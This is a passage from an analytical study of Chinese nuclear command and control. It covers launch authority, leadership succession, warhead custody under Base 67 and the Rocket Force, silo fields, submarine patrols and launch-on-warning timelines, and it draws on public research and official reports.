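The three accounts of the launch decision normally point to the same man, since one person has usually led both the party and the commission. They differ only when different people hold the two posts, which has happened twice since China acquired a working missile force.

| Period | If the commission decides | If the Standing Committee decides first | If the chairman decides |
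|---|---|---|---|
| **Mao, to 1976** | Mao's commission | Mao's committee | Mao |
| **Deng, 1987–1989** | Deng's commission | A committee without Deng | Deng |
| **Jiang and Hu, 2002–2004** | Jiang's commission | Hu's committee, without Jiang | Jiang |
| **Xi, since 2012** | Xi's commission | Xi's committee | Xi |

Mao led the party and chaired the CMC, and nobody could have ordered a nuclear attack against his wishes and expected to survive politically, so the formal procedure hardly mattered. According to Lewis and Xue, Mao and the other founding leaders gave the missile force general policy guidance but no detailed strategy. That guidance included keeping the weapons off alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) attributes this choice to a plan to use the weapons only in retaliation, and to a belief that it would raise China's international standing by setting it apart from the United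 States and the Soviet Union. The October 1969 alert is the one occasion when the command system may have acted without Mao's approval.

Deng Xiaoping is the most revealing case. He chaired the Central Military Commission (CMC) through most of the 1980s while other men served as general secretary, and he left the Politburo Standing Committee in 1987. If the Standing Committee had to decide first, then for two years the most powerful man in China had no formal part in deciding on nuclear war and received the authority only afterwards. Few people who worked with him would have believed that. His position fits much better with the view that the chairman decides, or that the CMC does, because he ran it.

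But Deng's power did not depend on the chairmanship either. He gave it to Jiang Zemin in 1989, yet Lewis and Xue treat the Deng era as lasting until he died in 1997. A launch order from the retired Deng in the early 1990s would have had no legal force, but a missile commander would have needed courage to ignore it. A legal order would have had to come from Jiang, who would most likely have called Deng first.

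The same question arose from 2002 to 2004, under less powerful leaders. Hu Jintao became general secretary in November 2002. Jiang left the Standing Committee but remained chairman of the CMC until 2004, when Hu succeeded him. In Lewis and Xue's account, Hu's Standing Committee would have made any nuclear decision and passed it to the CMC, which Jiang chaired. In Kulacki's, Jiang would have made the decision and consulted a committee he no longer led.

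Lewis and Xue themselves provide some evidence about who controlled military policy in those months. On 27 December 2002, about six weeks after Hu took over the party, Jiang changed the PLA's basic strategic guideline. He put more weight on wars fought with modern information technology and removed a reference to nuclear deterrence that the commission had inserted in 1999. Hu led the party but did not yet have the military portfolio. Changing the guideline is different from ordering a launch, and the Standing Committee may have approved the change beforehand. Still, it would have shown officers whose instructions to follow.

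Xi holds every post, so the three accounts agree again. They conflicted for four months during his accession, because he became chairman of the party's commission on 15 November 2012 but of the state's only on 14 March 2013. In between, the law made Hu responsible for the armed forces while the party named Xi. There is no sign that any officer was unsure who was in command, which shows how little the state title matters.

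In these cases, the best single guide to who could have ordered a launch is who chaired the party's Central Military Commission. The strongest leader nearly always took care to hold that post or choose who held it, which counts against the most extreme version of the personal explanation, that officers simply obey the strongest leader. The exception is Deng in retirement, when he and the chairman might have given different orders and the formal rules could not have settled what a commander should do.

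### If the leader dies or cannot be reached

Because control is concentrated at the top, an enemy that killed the chairman or cut him off from his forces might prevent retaliation without finding any missiles. A state can reduce this danger by hiding its leaders, deciding in advance who takes over, or letting lower commanders launch on their own if they lose contact with the leadership. China has invested heavily in hiding its leaders, but it has published no rule on who would take over command.

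According to the 2024 study, China has at least two nuclear command centres besides the one in Beijing, in Shanxi and Hubei provinces, and a growing number of deeply buried bunkers, which the study calls "dragon lairs". These suggest, according to the study, that China plans to keep its government and command system working through a nuclear war. The missile force has its own spare command posts, known as reserve and rear posts. Cunningham notes that the force staffs these only on the second and third alert tiers. They would therefore be empty during a surprise attack in peacetime, which makes such an attack more dangerous to Chinese command than one that follows weeks of tension.

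China's constitution provides no successor or acting replacement for the chairman of the CMC, who commands the country's missiles. It creates vice chairpersons but gives them no power to stand in for the chairman. It does provide for succession to the presidency, which carries no command over missiles. Under Article 84, the vice president takes over if the president dies, and if both posts are vacant, the head of the legislature's Standing Committee acts as president until an election.

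Only the full National People's Congress can elect a new chair of the state Central Military Commission. It normally meets once a year, though its Standing Committee can call an extra session. Between sessions, the Standing Committee can appoint other members of the commission, but only if the chair nominates them, so it cannot appoint any once the chair is dead. The party would choose the successor itself, as it always does, but in a nuclear war it might have only minutes to do so, and some of the people who would normally choose might also be dead.

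In peacetime a vice chairman would naturally take charge for a few days, but the post may be vacant or in dispute, and recent purges have thinned the commission. A chairman who is alive in a bunker with no working telephone is a harder case, because he has not vacated his post. A vice chairman who ordered a launch in his place might be saving the country's deterrent or usurping the chairman's authority, and the units receiving the order would face the same problem as those that heard from Lin Biao.

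Chinese leaders could avoid these problems by giving lower commanders advance permission to launch. Cunningham found no sign that they have, and the design of the land-based force also suggests they have not. Sending officers with orders when every link is down makes sense only if units are supposed to wait for those orders. Advance permission would also be of little use to land-based crews in peacetime, because they have no warheads. But no messenger can reach a submarine at sea, and Wu has suggested that this may lead Chinese leaders to consider giving submarine crews advance authority.

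The lack of evidence that brigades are permitted to fire if they lose contact with Beijing is a weaker reason to rule it out than it seems. Such an order would be among the most closely guarded documents in China and would not appear in a textbook for mid-ranking officers. The leadership would not need to write it into peacetime regulations either. It could issue the order after raising the force to the third tier, with warheads already on the missiles, and withdraw it when the crisis passed. Studies of how China organises its missile force in peacetime could miss such a practice entirely.

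## What stands between a missile unit and a warhead

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, China probably stores nearly all its warheads separately from the launchers in peacetime. Most missile crews would therefore need to receive a warhead before they could carry out a nuclear launch order. Arming one missile takes the cooperation of the central warhead store, the units that transport warheads, a smaller store in the missile Base's own area and the brigade that will fire the missile. This protects the party better against a brigade commander, who has authority over only the brigade, than against the commander of the Rocket Force, who has authority over all these organisations because the missile force took over the central store in about 1980.

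### Two studies of the warhead stores

Before 2010, foreign specialists disagreed about which part of the Chinese state held the warheads. Mark Stokes, a former US defence attaché in Beijing, addressed the question in *China's Nuclear Warhead Storage and Handling System*, a paper for the Project 2049 Institute in Washington. According to *China's Central Nuke Storage ID'd* (Minnick, 2010), Stokes found the central store by reading Chinese-language publications from the PLA and other government bodies. He thought Western arms-control experts had dealt with Chinese civilians and wrongly assumed that these civilians controlled the stockpile.

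Stokes concluded that the army held the warheads. According to The Washington Times (2010), he found that the CMC owned the control system, the Second Artillery ran it, and Base 22, now Base 67, stored and managed most of the warheads. In a passage reproduced by Arms Control Wonk, he wrote that the Second Artillery also appeared to hold the warheads that the air force and navy might deliver, and to manage its warheads outside the civilian system that guards and accounts for nuclear materials. This suggests that no civilian agency kept its own count of them.

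Stokes pieced this together from scattered articles, inferring what many units did from what the press happened to mention. He believed Chinese censorship had relaxed enough to allow a first attempt. The army has also changed since then, and the missile force renumbered its Bases in 2017.

Matthew Bruzzese's *Dancers at the Knife's Edge*, a March 2026 report for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, updates and builds on the work of Stokes, who had shown that a separate organisation kept the warheads. It adds detail about the custodians' working lives and the links between that organisation and the launch brigades, including the technical battalions inside the brigades. It also finds that Rocket Force headquarters sets the number and timing of warhead transfers, under orders from the CMC. This finding matters most for party control, because it means the missile force's own commanders help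 decide where the warheads are.

Neither study had access to the regulations that custodians follow, so both are better evidence for which units exist and what they do than for what a custodian must check before releasing a warhead.

When Stokes's paper appeared, Minnick asked two other specialists about central storage. Hans Kristensen, who directs the Nuclear Information Project at the Federation of American Scientists, thought it reflected the CMC's interest in keeping control. Li Bin, the Chinese scholar, stressed the risk of accidents. He said American and Russian missiles are on alert and could go off by mistake, while China's so-called nuclear missiles "are not nuclear in peacetime".

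Fear of accidents explains why warheads are kept off missiles, but not why a separate organisation looks after them. A brigade could store its own warheads in a bunker near the launchers and be nearly as safe from an accidental launch. Giving the warheads to people under a different commander makes more sense if the leadership also worries about what the brigade might do on purpose. The other possible reason is that checking warheads takes specialist skill, and it is cheaper to train one organisation to do it well than to train every brigade.

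### One warhead's journey

The table lists the steps that take a warhead from the central store to a launcher. Their order is reasonably clear. The gaps in the last column are mostly about authority, which is what outsiders would most like to know.

| Stage | Who holds the warhead | Who moves it | Whose order it needs | What is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Central store** | Base 67 | Nobody | None while it stays there | How much of the stockpile is here |
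| **To a missile Base's area** | Base 67, until the handover | Base 67's transport unit | The CMC's, with Rocket Force headquarters setting number and timing | Whether the CMC approves each transfer |
| **Regional store** | Probably the Base's equipment inspection unit | Nobody | None while it stays there | Whether Base 67 keeps authority over it |
| **To a brigade** | The Base's units, until the handover | The Base's transport unit | The top leadership's, raising the alert level | Who signs for it at the brigade |
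| **Mating** | Probably the brigade's technical battalion | The brigade | Not published | Where and when it happens |
| **On the launcher** | The launch company | The launch company | A separate launch order from the CMC | Whether a lock still disables it |

Base 67 stores, tests, guards and moves warheads. Its main store has controlled temperature and humidity and a computerised inventory, according to a Washington Times report on Stokes's paper. China also kept warheads apart from missile fuel, so a unit with an older liquid-fuelled missile needed separate deliveries of fuel and warheads before it could launch. A unit with solid-fuelled missiles needs only the warheads delivered.

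Cunningham notes that the central depot, Base 67, has the same rank as a missile Base. This is an important protection because a missile Base commander cannot give orders to the commander of Base 67, who is his equal, and a brigade commander is junior to both. Anyone at a missile Base who wants a warhead has to ask Rocket Force headquarters and wait for it to send an order down to Base 67.

Cunningham and Bruzzese seem at first to disagree about the order that sends warheads to missile units. Cunningham writes that warheads may go to the units for mating only when the CMC and the Politburo raise the alert level. But some warheads are already outside the central store in peacetime. According to a China Aerospace Studies Institute briefing, most are in long-term storage at Base 67, and a small number are kept at each missile Base under what is described as an equipment inspection regiment.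 Stokes likewise told Minnick that warheads moved back and forth between the central store and the missile Bases.

The two accounts fit together if they describe different movements. Routine transfers would keep the regional stores supplied, and Rocket Force headquarters would manage them under the CMC's orders. Sending a warhead from a store to a brigade would be a step towards using it and would require the leaders to raise the alert level. If so, the leadership's strictest rule applies to the move from store to brigade, and supplying the stores in peacetime is closer to ordinary military administration.

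How much discretion headquarters has over warhead movements depends on how detailed the CMC's transfer orders are. If the commission approves each movement by number, date and destination, headquarters only carries out instructions, and a movement without an order would be obviously irregular. If the commission issues a general order to keep the regional stores at a certain level, headquarters can decide when to move warheads without asking permission. Bruzzese's finding that headquarters sets the number and timing suggests the looser arrangement, although the CMC could still be monitoring the totals.

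The sources differ about who is responsible for the warhead once it reaches a missile Base's area. According to the institute's briefing, the Base's own inspection unit manages it. A table of Chinese missile units in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists Base 67 as responsible for the smaller regional stores as well as the central one. Both could be partly right if the inspection unit does the daily work while Base 67 sets the technical rules and keeps the records. The difference is hard to see from outside, but it determines whether a missile Base's commander has any nuclear warheads under his own command in peacetime.

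The clearest published description of a missile Base's support units, in the Project 2049 Institute's *Bound to fail*, dates from 2011. It lists four missile brigades and five support regiments under Base 55 in Hunan province. One regiment trained recruits, one kept launch vehicles ready, one ran communications, and one managed the storage of missiles and of what the institute calls nuclear warhead components. The fifth, a "special mobility regiment", carried warhead components or missile assemblies from underground stores to launch positions.

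Under this arrangement, different people stored and moved the warheads at a missile Base, and neither group belonged to a launch brigade. But the regiment that stored the warhead components also stored missiles. At the central store, a separate organisation of equal rank keeps warheads apart from the missile force's fighting units. At Base 55, the separation was between regiments with the same commander, and the storage regiment presumably kept warhead components and missiles in different parts of a depot.

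"Components" may also mean that the regional stores held incomplete warheads. If an essential part was kept elsewhere, those warheads would have been less dangerous in the wrong hands than complete ones. But writers on missiles use the word loosely, and the institute may have meant only that the warhead is one component of the missile.

Mating, or fitting the warhead to the missile, is the least understood step. It changes who can start a nuclear war, because it gives the brigade a complete nuclear weapon. The technical battalion, which looks after the brigade's missiles, is the obvious unit to do the work, probably with specialists from the Base's inspection unit. It could do it at the brigade's garrison, at a shelter where the missile waits, or at the launch position. If crews fit warheads at the garrison early in a crisis, many brigade officers may have usable weapons for days or weeks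 while the leaders decide whether to use them. If inspection specialists bring the warhead to the launch position and fit it there, they keep custody until shortly before launch, and the leadership needs to trust the brigade for a much shorter time. The Project 2049 Institute's description of Base 55 fits either method, because the Base's mobility regiment might have carried warheads alone or missiles with warheads already fitted.

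It is also uncertain whether units ever mate warheads to missiles in peacetime. The institute's briefing says that they do not "regularly" do so, which allows for exceptions. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a small number of land-based missiles may reach full alert with warheads during training exercises. Cunningham found press reports of underground exercises with real weapons and rationed food and water, but those weapons could have been missiles without real warheads. The same uncertainty applies on a larger scale to new silos and submarines.

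Attaching live warheads to missiles in exercises would teach crews to do it properly, and in 1991 the force's own analysts complained that launch battalions had too little such practice. But it would mean that brigades sometimes hold complete weapons outside a crisis, on the authority of a training plan. Many more people handle an exercise schedule than an alert order, and the leadership pays less attention to it.

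### Four disloyal officers

Storing warheads apart from missiles restrains a disloyal officer if he needs the agreement of someone outside his command to get a warhead. It therefore protects the leadership very well against junior commanders, but less well the more senior the commander is.

A brigade commander has missiles, launch crews and a technical battalion that can probably mate a warhead to a missile, but in peacetime he has no warheads. The missile Base above him controls the regional store and the transport unit, and Rocket Force headquarters controls the central store. He could not order any of them to help, and an officer who asked for a warhead without an alert would immediately attract attention. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists 45 missile brigades, conventional and nuclear. The leadership does not have to be certain of every commander, because a mistake about one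 of them would not put a nuclear weapon in his hands.

This protection ends when the warheads go out to the brigades during an alert. An alert lasting several weeks would test the party's control much more than years of peace, and China has probably not been through one since it acquired modern missiles.

The commander of a missile Base has several brigades under him and, if the China Aerospace Studies Institute is right, also the unit that stores the nearby warheads and the unit that moves them. Everyone whose cooperation he needed to use those few warheads would then be his subordinate. His political commissar and the Base's party committee could oppose him, and so could any officer willing to report him to headquarters. But every large PLA unit has these party controls, including those with no nuclear weapons. Keeping warheads separate from missiles adds only more people who might refuse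 his orders.

If the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is right that Base 67 runs the regional stores, a missile Base commander would have to persuade an officer from another organisation, with its own commissar and its own reporting line to Beijing, to release warheads. That would put him in nearly the same position as the brigade commander. Whoever runs the regional stores, he could not reach the warheads in the central store, and he could do only so much with the small number sent forward. Leaders who worried about missile Base commanders would have good reason to keep that number small.

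**The commander of the Rocket Force** has had every unit on the warhead's route under his command since about 1980. His headquarters commands both Base 67 and the missile Bases, and it sets the number and timing of warhead transfers.

The change is larger than it looks on an organisation chart. Suppose, using invented figures, that custodians had a 1% chance of releasing a warhead to a brigade commander with no authority over them, and a 50% chance of releasing it on what looked like a normal order from their own headquarters. They would then reduce the risk from the brigade commander a hundredfold, but the risk from headquarters only by half. Adding more units to the route would help little if each of them treated an order from headquarters as enough.

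Russia deals with this problem by giving central custody of its warheads to a defence ministry directorate that is separate from the services that would fire them. China had a similar arrangement while the defence science commission ran Base 22. The leadership could restore it by putting Base 67 directly under the CMC. It has not done so in more than forty years, through several reorganisations, which suggests that it either trusts the missile force's headquarters or relies on other means to watch it.

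There are probably other ways to stop headquarters from secretly arming its own brigades. The commander shares authority with a political commissar and a party committee, and he would need the help of staff officers and communications units who could report him. Moving warheads and putting brigades on alert takes time, and somebody in Beijing would probably notice. After the Cultural Revolution, the CMC also had a dedicated communications network for managing warheads. If the CMC can check Base 67's inventory directly, or if Base 67 must confirm a release with the CMC, headquarters cannot arm its brigades in secret. Stokes described the CMC as the owner of a system that the Second Artillery operated, which would fit either arrangement. No published source confirms that either exists, and this is the most important missing fact about the warhead system for understanding the party's control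 of its own generals.

The military already has China's nuclear warheads, as Stokes pointed out in 2010. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that Xi's purge of officers, including leaders of the Rocket Force, makes it seem unlikely that the leadership would hand warheads to "the military" in normal circumstances. This argument makes sense for the launch brigades, which do not hold warheads, because a suspicious leader might well delay giving them any. It does not work for Rocket Force headquarters, where several of the purged officers served, because headquarters commanded the warheads throughout. If Xi distrusts headquarters, keeping the warheads in the mountain does not protect him against it.

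A vice chairman of the CMC would not need to bypass the system, because Base 67 and the missile units take orders from the commission. An order in its name would look proper at every level. Lin Biao's 1969 alert went out this way. In one respect, a vice chairman today would have an easier task than Lin, who did not control the main warhead store. The Rocket Force now holds both the missiles and the warheads, so an order would need to pass through only one chain of command.

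Other changes since 1969 make it harder for a vice chairman to issue an alert order without approval. Officers can now check with Beijing by several independent means, and under the chairman responsibility system a careful officer knows to ask whether the chairman has approved. If Cunningham is right that leaders on both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must authorise an alert, a vice chairman would also have to forge the Standing Committee's agreement. This helps only if the officers who release the warheads can see that both bodies have agreed, which they cannot do if they receive a single order from the CMC.

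Separate storage would still slow a vice chairman down, giving the chairman time to find out and countermand the order. In a power struggle, those few hours could be decisive. Nothing in the system could stop the chairman himself, and the party would not want it to, because its doctrine is to protect his control of the army.

If Stokes was right that the missile force holds the navy's and air force's warheads, a navy or air force commander who wanted one would need another service's consent. Missile commanders have not faced that kind of outside check since about 1980. But Stokes's evidence is sixteen years old, and Cunningham found that the navy's role in handling warheads for its submarines was unknown.

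The transfer of about 1980 makes more sense if leaders worried mostly about accidents and local commanders, and dealt with senior generals by choosing, watching and removing them. The simplest version of the political-control explanation does not easily account for it. In practice the party relies on rules and distance at the bottom of the missile force and on its judgement of individuals at the top, where the personal explanation fits best.

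### The people who look after the warheads

Every check in the system is a person who might refuse an order, so it matters who the custodians are and how the party chooses them. Cunningham found that very little is known about China's personnel systems for preventing unauthorised use. As far as outsiders know, the party relies on the same vetting, commissars and political training as in the rest of the army. The training teaches soldiers that they serve the party and not their commander.

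This last lesson is rather abstract for most soldiers, but a warhead custodian could have to apply it by refusing his own superior. He will almost never have enough information to know when he should. Political training can make him willing to disobey a traitor, but it can't help him recognize one over the telephone. He needs a way to ask someone outside his own chain of command, and a reasonable belief that asking will not ruin his career. The party's loyalty campaigns do little to give him that belief, because they mostly reward officers who agree promptly.

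The party also needs custodians to be good technicians, and the two requirements can conflict. A political test that is too strict removes people who are hard to replace, as the persecution at Factory 221 did, while one that is too lax leaves warheads with people the leadership does not know well. Base 22 avoided much of this difficulty in its early years because Yao Shumei, its commissar until 1979, stayed long enough for his superiors to judge him and for him to judge his subordinates.

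This stability seems to have been difficult to maintain. Bruzzese found that the custodians faced remote postings, abrupt transfers in 2017, ageing equipment and exposure to contaminated dust.

Warhead custodians serve in remote places because warheads are stored where few people go. Isolation also has a political advantage, since custodians have little contact with commanders who might want to win them over. But it makes the best technicians, who can find work in a city, harder to recruit and keep, and it separates people from their families for long periods. Boredom and resentment can make even a politically reliable custodian careless.

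The abrupt transfers happened in the same year as the renumbering of the Bases. Sudden transfers break up groups that have learned to notice when a colleague is behaving oddly. They also break up groups that have become too close, which a leadership worried about conspiracies may want. Good practice would be to move custodians regularly and a few at a time, so that experienced people are always present. After a sudden reorganisation, the officers signing for warheads may hardly know one another for a while.

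Contaminated dust is primarily a health problem, and it recalls the compensation claims by veterans of Base 22's old units. The complaints are decades apart and came to light in different ways, so it is harder to dismiss either as one group's grievance. They also matter for control of the weapons, because people who think their employer is hiding risks from them may start hiding things in return, including mistakes.

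The finding about ageing equipment is the hardest to weigh. Stokes thought in 2010 that the central store might be "one of the most secure warhead stockpile facilities in the world". Bruzzese's evidence does not necessarily contradict him, because a store inside a mountain can keep intruders out even if its test instruments are wearing out. Old instruments are more likely to give false readings, which could send a faulty warhead to a brigade or keep a good one in the workshop. Stokes also judged the store from published descriptions, without visiting it, and Chinese articles about a secret depot are unlikely to describe its broken machinery in detail.

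The accounts of hardship need the same caution, because they may make conditions look worse than they usually are. Chinese military writers often describe bad conditions to praise the soldiers who put up with them. The conditions are probably real, but the articles probably pick out the most dramatic cases and end with everyone in high spirits. Inspection results may also be too favorable. Cunningham cites media reports that some missile units trained to satisfy the evaluation standards. If custodians do the same, the CMC could receive excellent reports about a store whose staff are tired, new to each other and working with poor instruments.

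## Whether separate storage can survive silos, submarines and faster launch

The long route from the central warhead store to a launcher gives China's leaders time to notice a disloyal officer, but the journey would take too long during a nuclear attack. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly from the United States to China, and a missile from a submarine in the western Pacific could arrive sooner. The store in the Qinling mountains is some 1,200 kilometres in a straight line from the new missile silos at Yumen, in Gansu province. A train averaging 60 kilometres an hour would need 20 hours to travel that far, not counting the time custodians would need to load the warheads, drive them to the silos and fit them.

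If the warheads were kept in a tunnel beside the silos, they would not have to come by train, but crews would still have to fit them to the missiles. Ten teams, each taking two hours to fetch and fit a warhead, would need 24 hours to arm a field of 120 silos. A force that plans to launch on warning must therefore already have warheads on its missiles when the warning comes.

China could store its warheads separately in quiet times and fit them to missiles when a crisis began, as its alert system already provides. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists argues that an attack on China would probably follow a period of tension, or even a conventional war, giving crews time to fit the warheads. Leaders who accept this can plan to launch on warning and still keep warheads off missiles in peacetime, but leaders who fear a surprise attack would have to trust some officers with usable nuclear weapons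 every day.

### What China has built

China began building three silo fields in its northern deserts in 2020. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists counts 120 silos at Yumen, 110 at Hami in eastern Xinjiang and 90 at Yulin, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia, all for solid-fuelled intercontinental missiles. China is adding another 30 silos for its older, liquid-fuelled DF-5. The 350 new silos outnumber Russia's silo-based missiles and equal about three-quarters of the American intercontinental missile force.

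A silo is a fixed target, so the missile inside is safest if it is launched before an attack lands, and solid fuel allows a quick launch. But the leadership may have had other reasons to build silos, such as getting past American missile defences, relying less on mobile launchers, or gaining prestige. Even empty silos are useful, because an enemy who cannot tell which ones hold missiles has to aim at least one warhead at each. The silos make launch on warning possible, but they are not proof that China has adopted it.

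The warning system is better evidence of intent because it has fewer other uses. When Cunningham described it in 2019, it consisted of radars on Chinese territory. By early 2025 China probably also had five early-warning satellites. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025), these can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. The department thinks China made progress in 2024 towards what Chinese texts call early warning counterstrike, and expects it to keep refining the capability for the rest of the decade.

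By American accounts, the Rocket Force has also held exercises in responding to warning of a nuclear strike since 2017. In December 2024 it fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession from a training centre, as a silo force would have to do before an attack landed.

In an exercise in November 2021, the directing staff told a launch battalion that an enemy missile would destroy it in five minutes. The standard response was to evacuate, but the commander ordered his men to launch from their current position. The published account does not make clear whether the battalion was nuclear or conventional, and he may already have had an order to fire. If he did not, he showed initiative that the party's leaders could not accept in a nuclear unit, though commanders want it in a conventional one.

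The arsenal has grown along with the silos. The Pentagon estimated that China had warheads in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s through 2024. Production slowed in 2024, but the Pentagon still expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates about 620 in 2026. To pass 1,000 by 2030, China would have to add roughly 95 a year, about the pace it kept between 2020 and 2024. The last three Pentagon reports have omitted an earlier projection of 1,500 by 2035.

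### Loaded silos may not be armed

The U.S. Department of Defense judges that China has "likely loaded" more than 100 of the silos in the three fields with DF-31-class missiles, and that they are very likely meant for early warning counterstrike. It does not mention warheads. Andrew Erickson, a specialist on the Chinese military, notes in *World's Fastest Nuclear Force Ramp-Up* (2025) that the department's figures were about a year old when it published them that December, so more silos may now be loaded.

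Nobody outside government has confirmed that missiles have been loaded into the silos. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no widespread loading at any of the three fields, although crews could have done the work on days without a usable picture. In April and May 2024, the images showed covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, but these were too low for crews to load missiles under them. The covers were probably there for repairs, after American intelligence reported that corrupt contractors had supplied silo lids that did not work properly.

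The stockpile estimates are weak evidence of how China stores its warheads. The Bulletin's researchers can reach the Pentagon's total of over 600 warheads from the launchers they can see only if they assign up to 160 warheads to the new silos. If the Pentagon's total is right, this suggests that China has made warheads for the silos. It does not show where those warheads are, because China would have to make them in advance whether it kept them on the missiles or stored them separately.

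The tunnels beside the silos are more informative. Builders finished two underground complexes at Hami in 2022 and 2023, and a third has been under construction at Yumen since early 2025, next to what looks like the field's headquarters. These would be sensible places to store warheads, which need protection from the desert's heat, dust and floods. If China intended to leave a warhead on every missile, it would have less need for large new stores a short drive from the silos. But it would still need somewhere to inspect and repair warheads, and the tunnels may not be for warheads at all.

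Analysts disagree about whether every silo field has a warhead store. *CMPR 2024 thoughts* (2024), a blog post on that year's Pentagon report, says that sizeable underground stores are visible at all the fields and are a sign that much of the force has moved to a higher alert. A year and a half later, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had found none at Yulin, where the land is flatter. If Yulin has no store, its warheads are either on the missiles or too far away for launch on warning without advance notice. The two accounts also draw opposite conclusions from similar construction, because a store close to the silos shortens the time needed to arm the missiles but also lets custodians keep the warheads off them until then.

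Even if the warheads stay in tunnels, the silo fields weaken the old arrangement. In his 2026 study of warhead custody, Matthew Bruzzese judges that brigade personnel probably fit warheads on site at the three fields, whereas for other brigades this work takes place at the level of the missile Base. A silo brigade would therefore need fewer outsiders to arm its missiles. It would also have far more missiles than an ordinary intercontinental missile brigade, which has six to 12 launchers, because the Pentagon lists each of the three fields as a single brigade.

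The Pentagon also places both Hami and Yumen under Base 64, which has its headquarters in Lanzhou. If that is correct, one Base commander is responsible for 230 of the 320 silos, a greater concentration of weapons in one command than at any earlier point in the force's history. Some analysts have suggested that the leadership may create new Bases for the fields, and it would have good reason to do so if it worries about generals becoming too powerful.

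### Submarines and bombers

A missile submarine must carry its warheads on patrol, because returning to port for them in a crisis would expose it when it most needs to hide. Its crew holds complete nuclear weapons for weeks, with no custodian from another organisation on board. The crew also has limited contact with Beijing, because most radio signals travel badly through seawater.

The leadership can deal with this in several ways, each with a drawback. It can send submarines out unarmed, which preserves its custody of the warheads but makes the patrols useful only for training. It can put locked warheads aboard, but an enemy could then disarm a submarine without finding it by destroying the transmitters that send the unlock code. It can also give the crew advance permission to fire, which Wu thought Chinese leaders might consider. If the crew lost contact, they would then have to judge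 whether the government had been destroyed or an antenna had broken, and a mistake could start a nuclear war.

The published evidence does not show whether China's missile submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol. China bases its six Type 094 submarines, each with 12 missile tubes, at Longpo on the island of Hainan. The Pentagon has described their patrols since 2021 as "near-continuous", which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists takes to mean that at least one boat is at sea some of the time. Satellite images from 8 March 2026 showed four boats at Longpo and the other two at a shipyard, so none was on patrol that day. Some American officials have told the Bulletin's researchers that the boats do carry warheads on patrol, but this is unconfirmed.

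Chinese publicity suggests that submarines carry nuclear warheads on patrol but has not confirmed it. In July 2025 state television showed a submarine on a strategic patrol, and a sailor said that his unit would fire its missiles "without hesitation" if ordered. On 6 July 2026 a submarine launched what appears to have been a JL-2, the older of its two types of missile, more than 7,200 kilometres into the Pacific. The test showed that a crew could fire at full range, but not whether the boats normally carry nuclear warheads.

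If the submarines are armed, the navy has had custody of nuclear warheads in peacetime, which the Central Military Commission has historically been reluctant to allow any service. This would be a bigger concession than arming silos, because loyal troops can surround a silo crew's fixed, guarded site or cut its power, but cannot easily stop a submarine crew without knowing where the submarine is.

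China's Type 094 submarines are noisy, so in a war the navy would probably keep them in protected waters, either in the South China Sea or in the Bohai Sea, the gulf nearest Beijing. This may make them easier for the party to supervise. In the South China Sea they usually seem to travel with surface ships and aircraft, which protect them from American forces but would also notice if a submarine left its station. A submarine in home waters is also closer to Chinese transmitters than one in the open Pacific.

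Whether China can keep its submarines so close and still threaten the continental United States depends on the range of its newer missile, the JL-3, which can fly about 10,000 kilometres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calculates that from northern Chinese waters it could hit only the north-western part of the continental United States. Erickson notes that a map in the Pentagon's 2025 report shows it reaching Washington, DC, and most of the country. By the Bulletin's figures, a submarine would have to sail past north-east Japan to threaten Washington, DC, which would take its crew much further from help and supervision.

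Bombers are easier to reconcile with separate storage. Only one air force unit, at Neixiang in Henan province, is publicly known to have a nuclear mission, with perhaps 20 H-6N aircraft and up to 20 missiles. The base has tunnels wide enough for the bombers. Warheads can stay in storage there or elsewhere until the leadership raises the alert, and the leadership can recall a bomber after take-off, but not a missile after launch. H-6Ns flew with Russian bombers over the Sea of Japan and the East China Sea in November 2024, but there is no sign that they carried nuclear weapons. However, the bombers' missiles give the air force a claim on warheads, all of which the missile force has probably held until now.

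### The minutes available for a decision

A timetable shows how little time launch on warning leaves for political control. The first two rows after the launch use the Pentagon's figures. The others assume a 30-minute flight, a radar with a range of 4,000 kilometres, and five minutes to send an order and launch the missiles from their silos.

| Minutes after enemy launch | Event |
|---|---|
| **0** | The enemy fires. |
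| **1.5** | A satellite detects the missile's heat. |
| **3 to 4** | An alert reaches a command centre in China. |
| **About 20** | A radar picks up the incoming warhead. |
| **25** | The leadership has its last chance to order a launch. |
| **30** | The warhead lands. |

A leader has about 20 minutes to act on satellite warning alone, but only about five after waiting for the radar. The United States depends on both types of sensor, and its military requires confirmation from two different sources of information before it retaliates on warning, which specialists call dual phenomenology. The rule is valuable because satellites and radars tend to fail for different reasons. If each system produced one ten-minute false alarm a year and the failures were unrelated, both would be wrong at the same time about once in 26,000 years.

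China has the equipment to follow such a rule but probably does not, according to *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026). PLA researchers want to combine data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. This is faster and compensates for errors in any one sensor, but an officer reading the result may not be able to tell whether the radar and the satellite agreed independently or one faulty reading dominated the calculation. A fault in the software that merges the data would affect all of it at once.

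Richter and Tom rely largely on technical journals written by engineers. A rule about when the Central Military Commission may fire would be secret and would not appear there, and Richter and Tom accept that nobody can judge China's rules with high confidence from such evidence. Their evidence is stronger on what Chinese specialists worry about. A 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence found that the writers mainly wanted to avoid missing something real, whereas American military analysts worried more about false alarms. Fear of missing a real attack is understandable in a country that long doubted whether its missiles would survive one.

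The timetable also matters to the dispute about who can order a launch. On any plausible timetable, the Politburo Standing Committee would not have time to assemble, and a rule requiring the leaders of both the committee and the commission to agree would be very hard to follow. Whatever the written procedure says, launch on warning would tend to leave the decision to the chairman and whoever can reach him within minutes. Alternatively, the leadership could decide during a crisis, before any alarm, how it will respond to a confirmed one, and leave officers to confirm it. That would come close to the pre-delegation that Chinese leaders seem always to have avoided.

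### No first use and the risk of a false alarm

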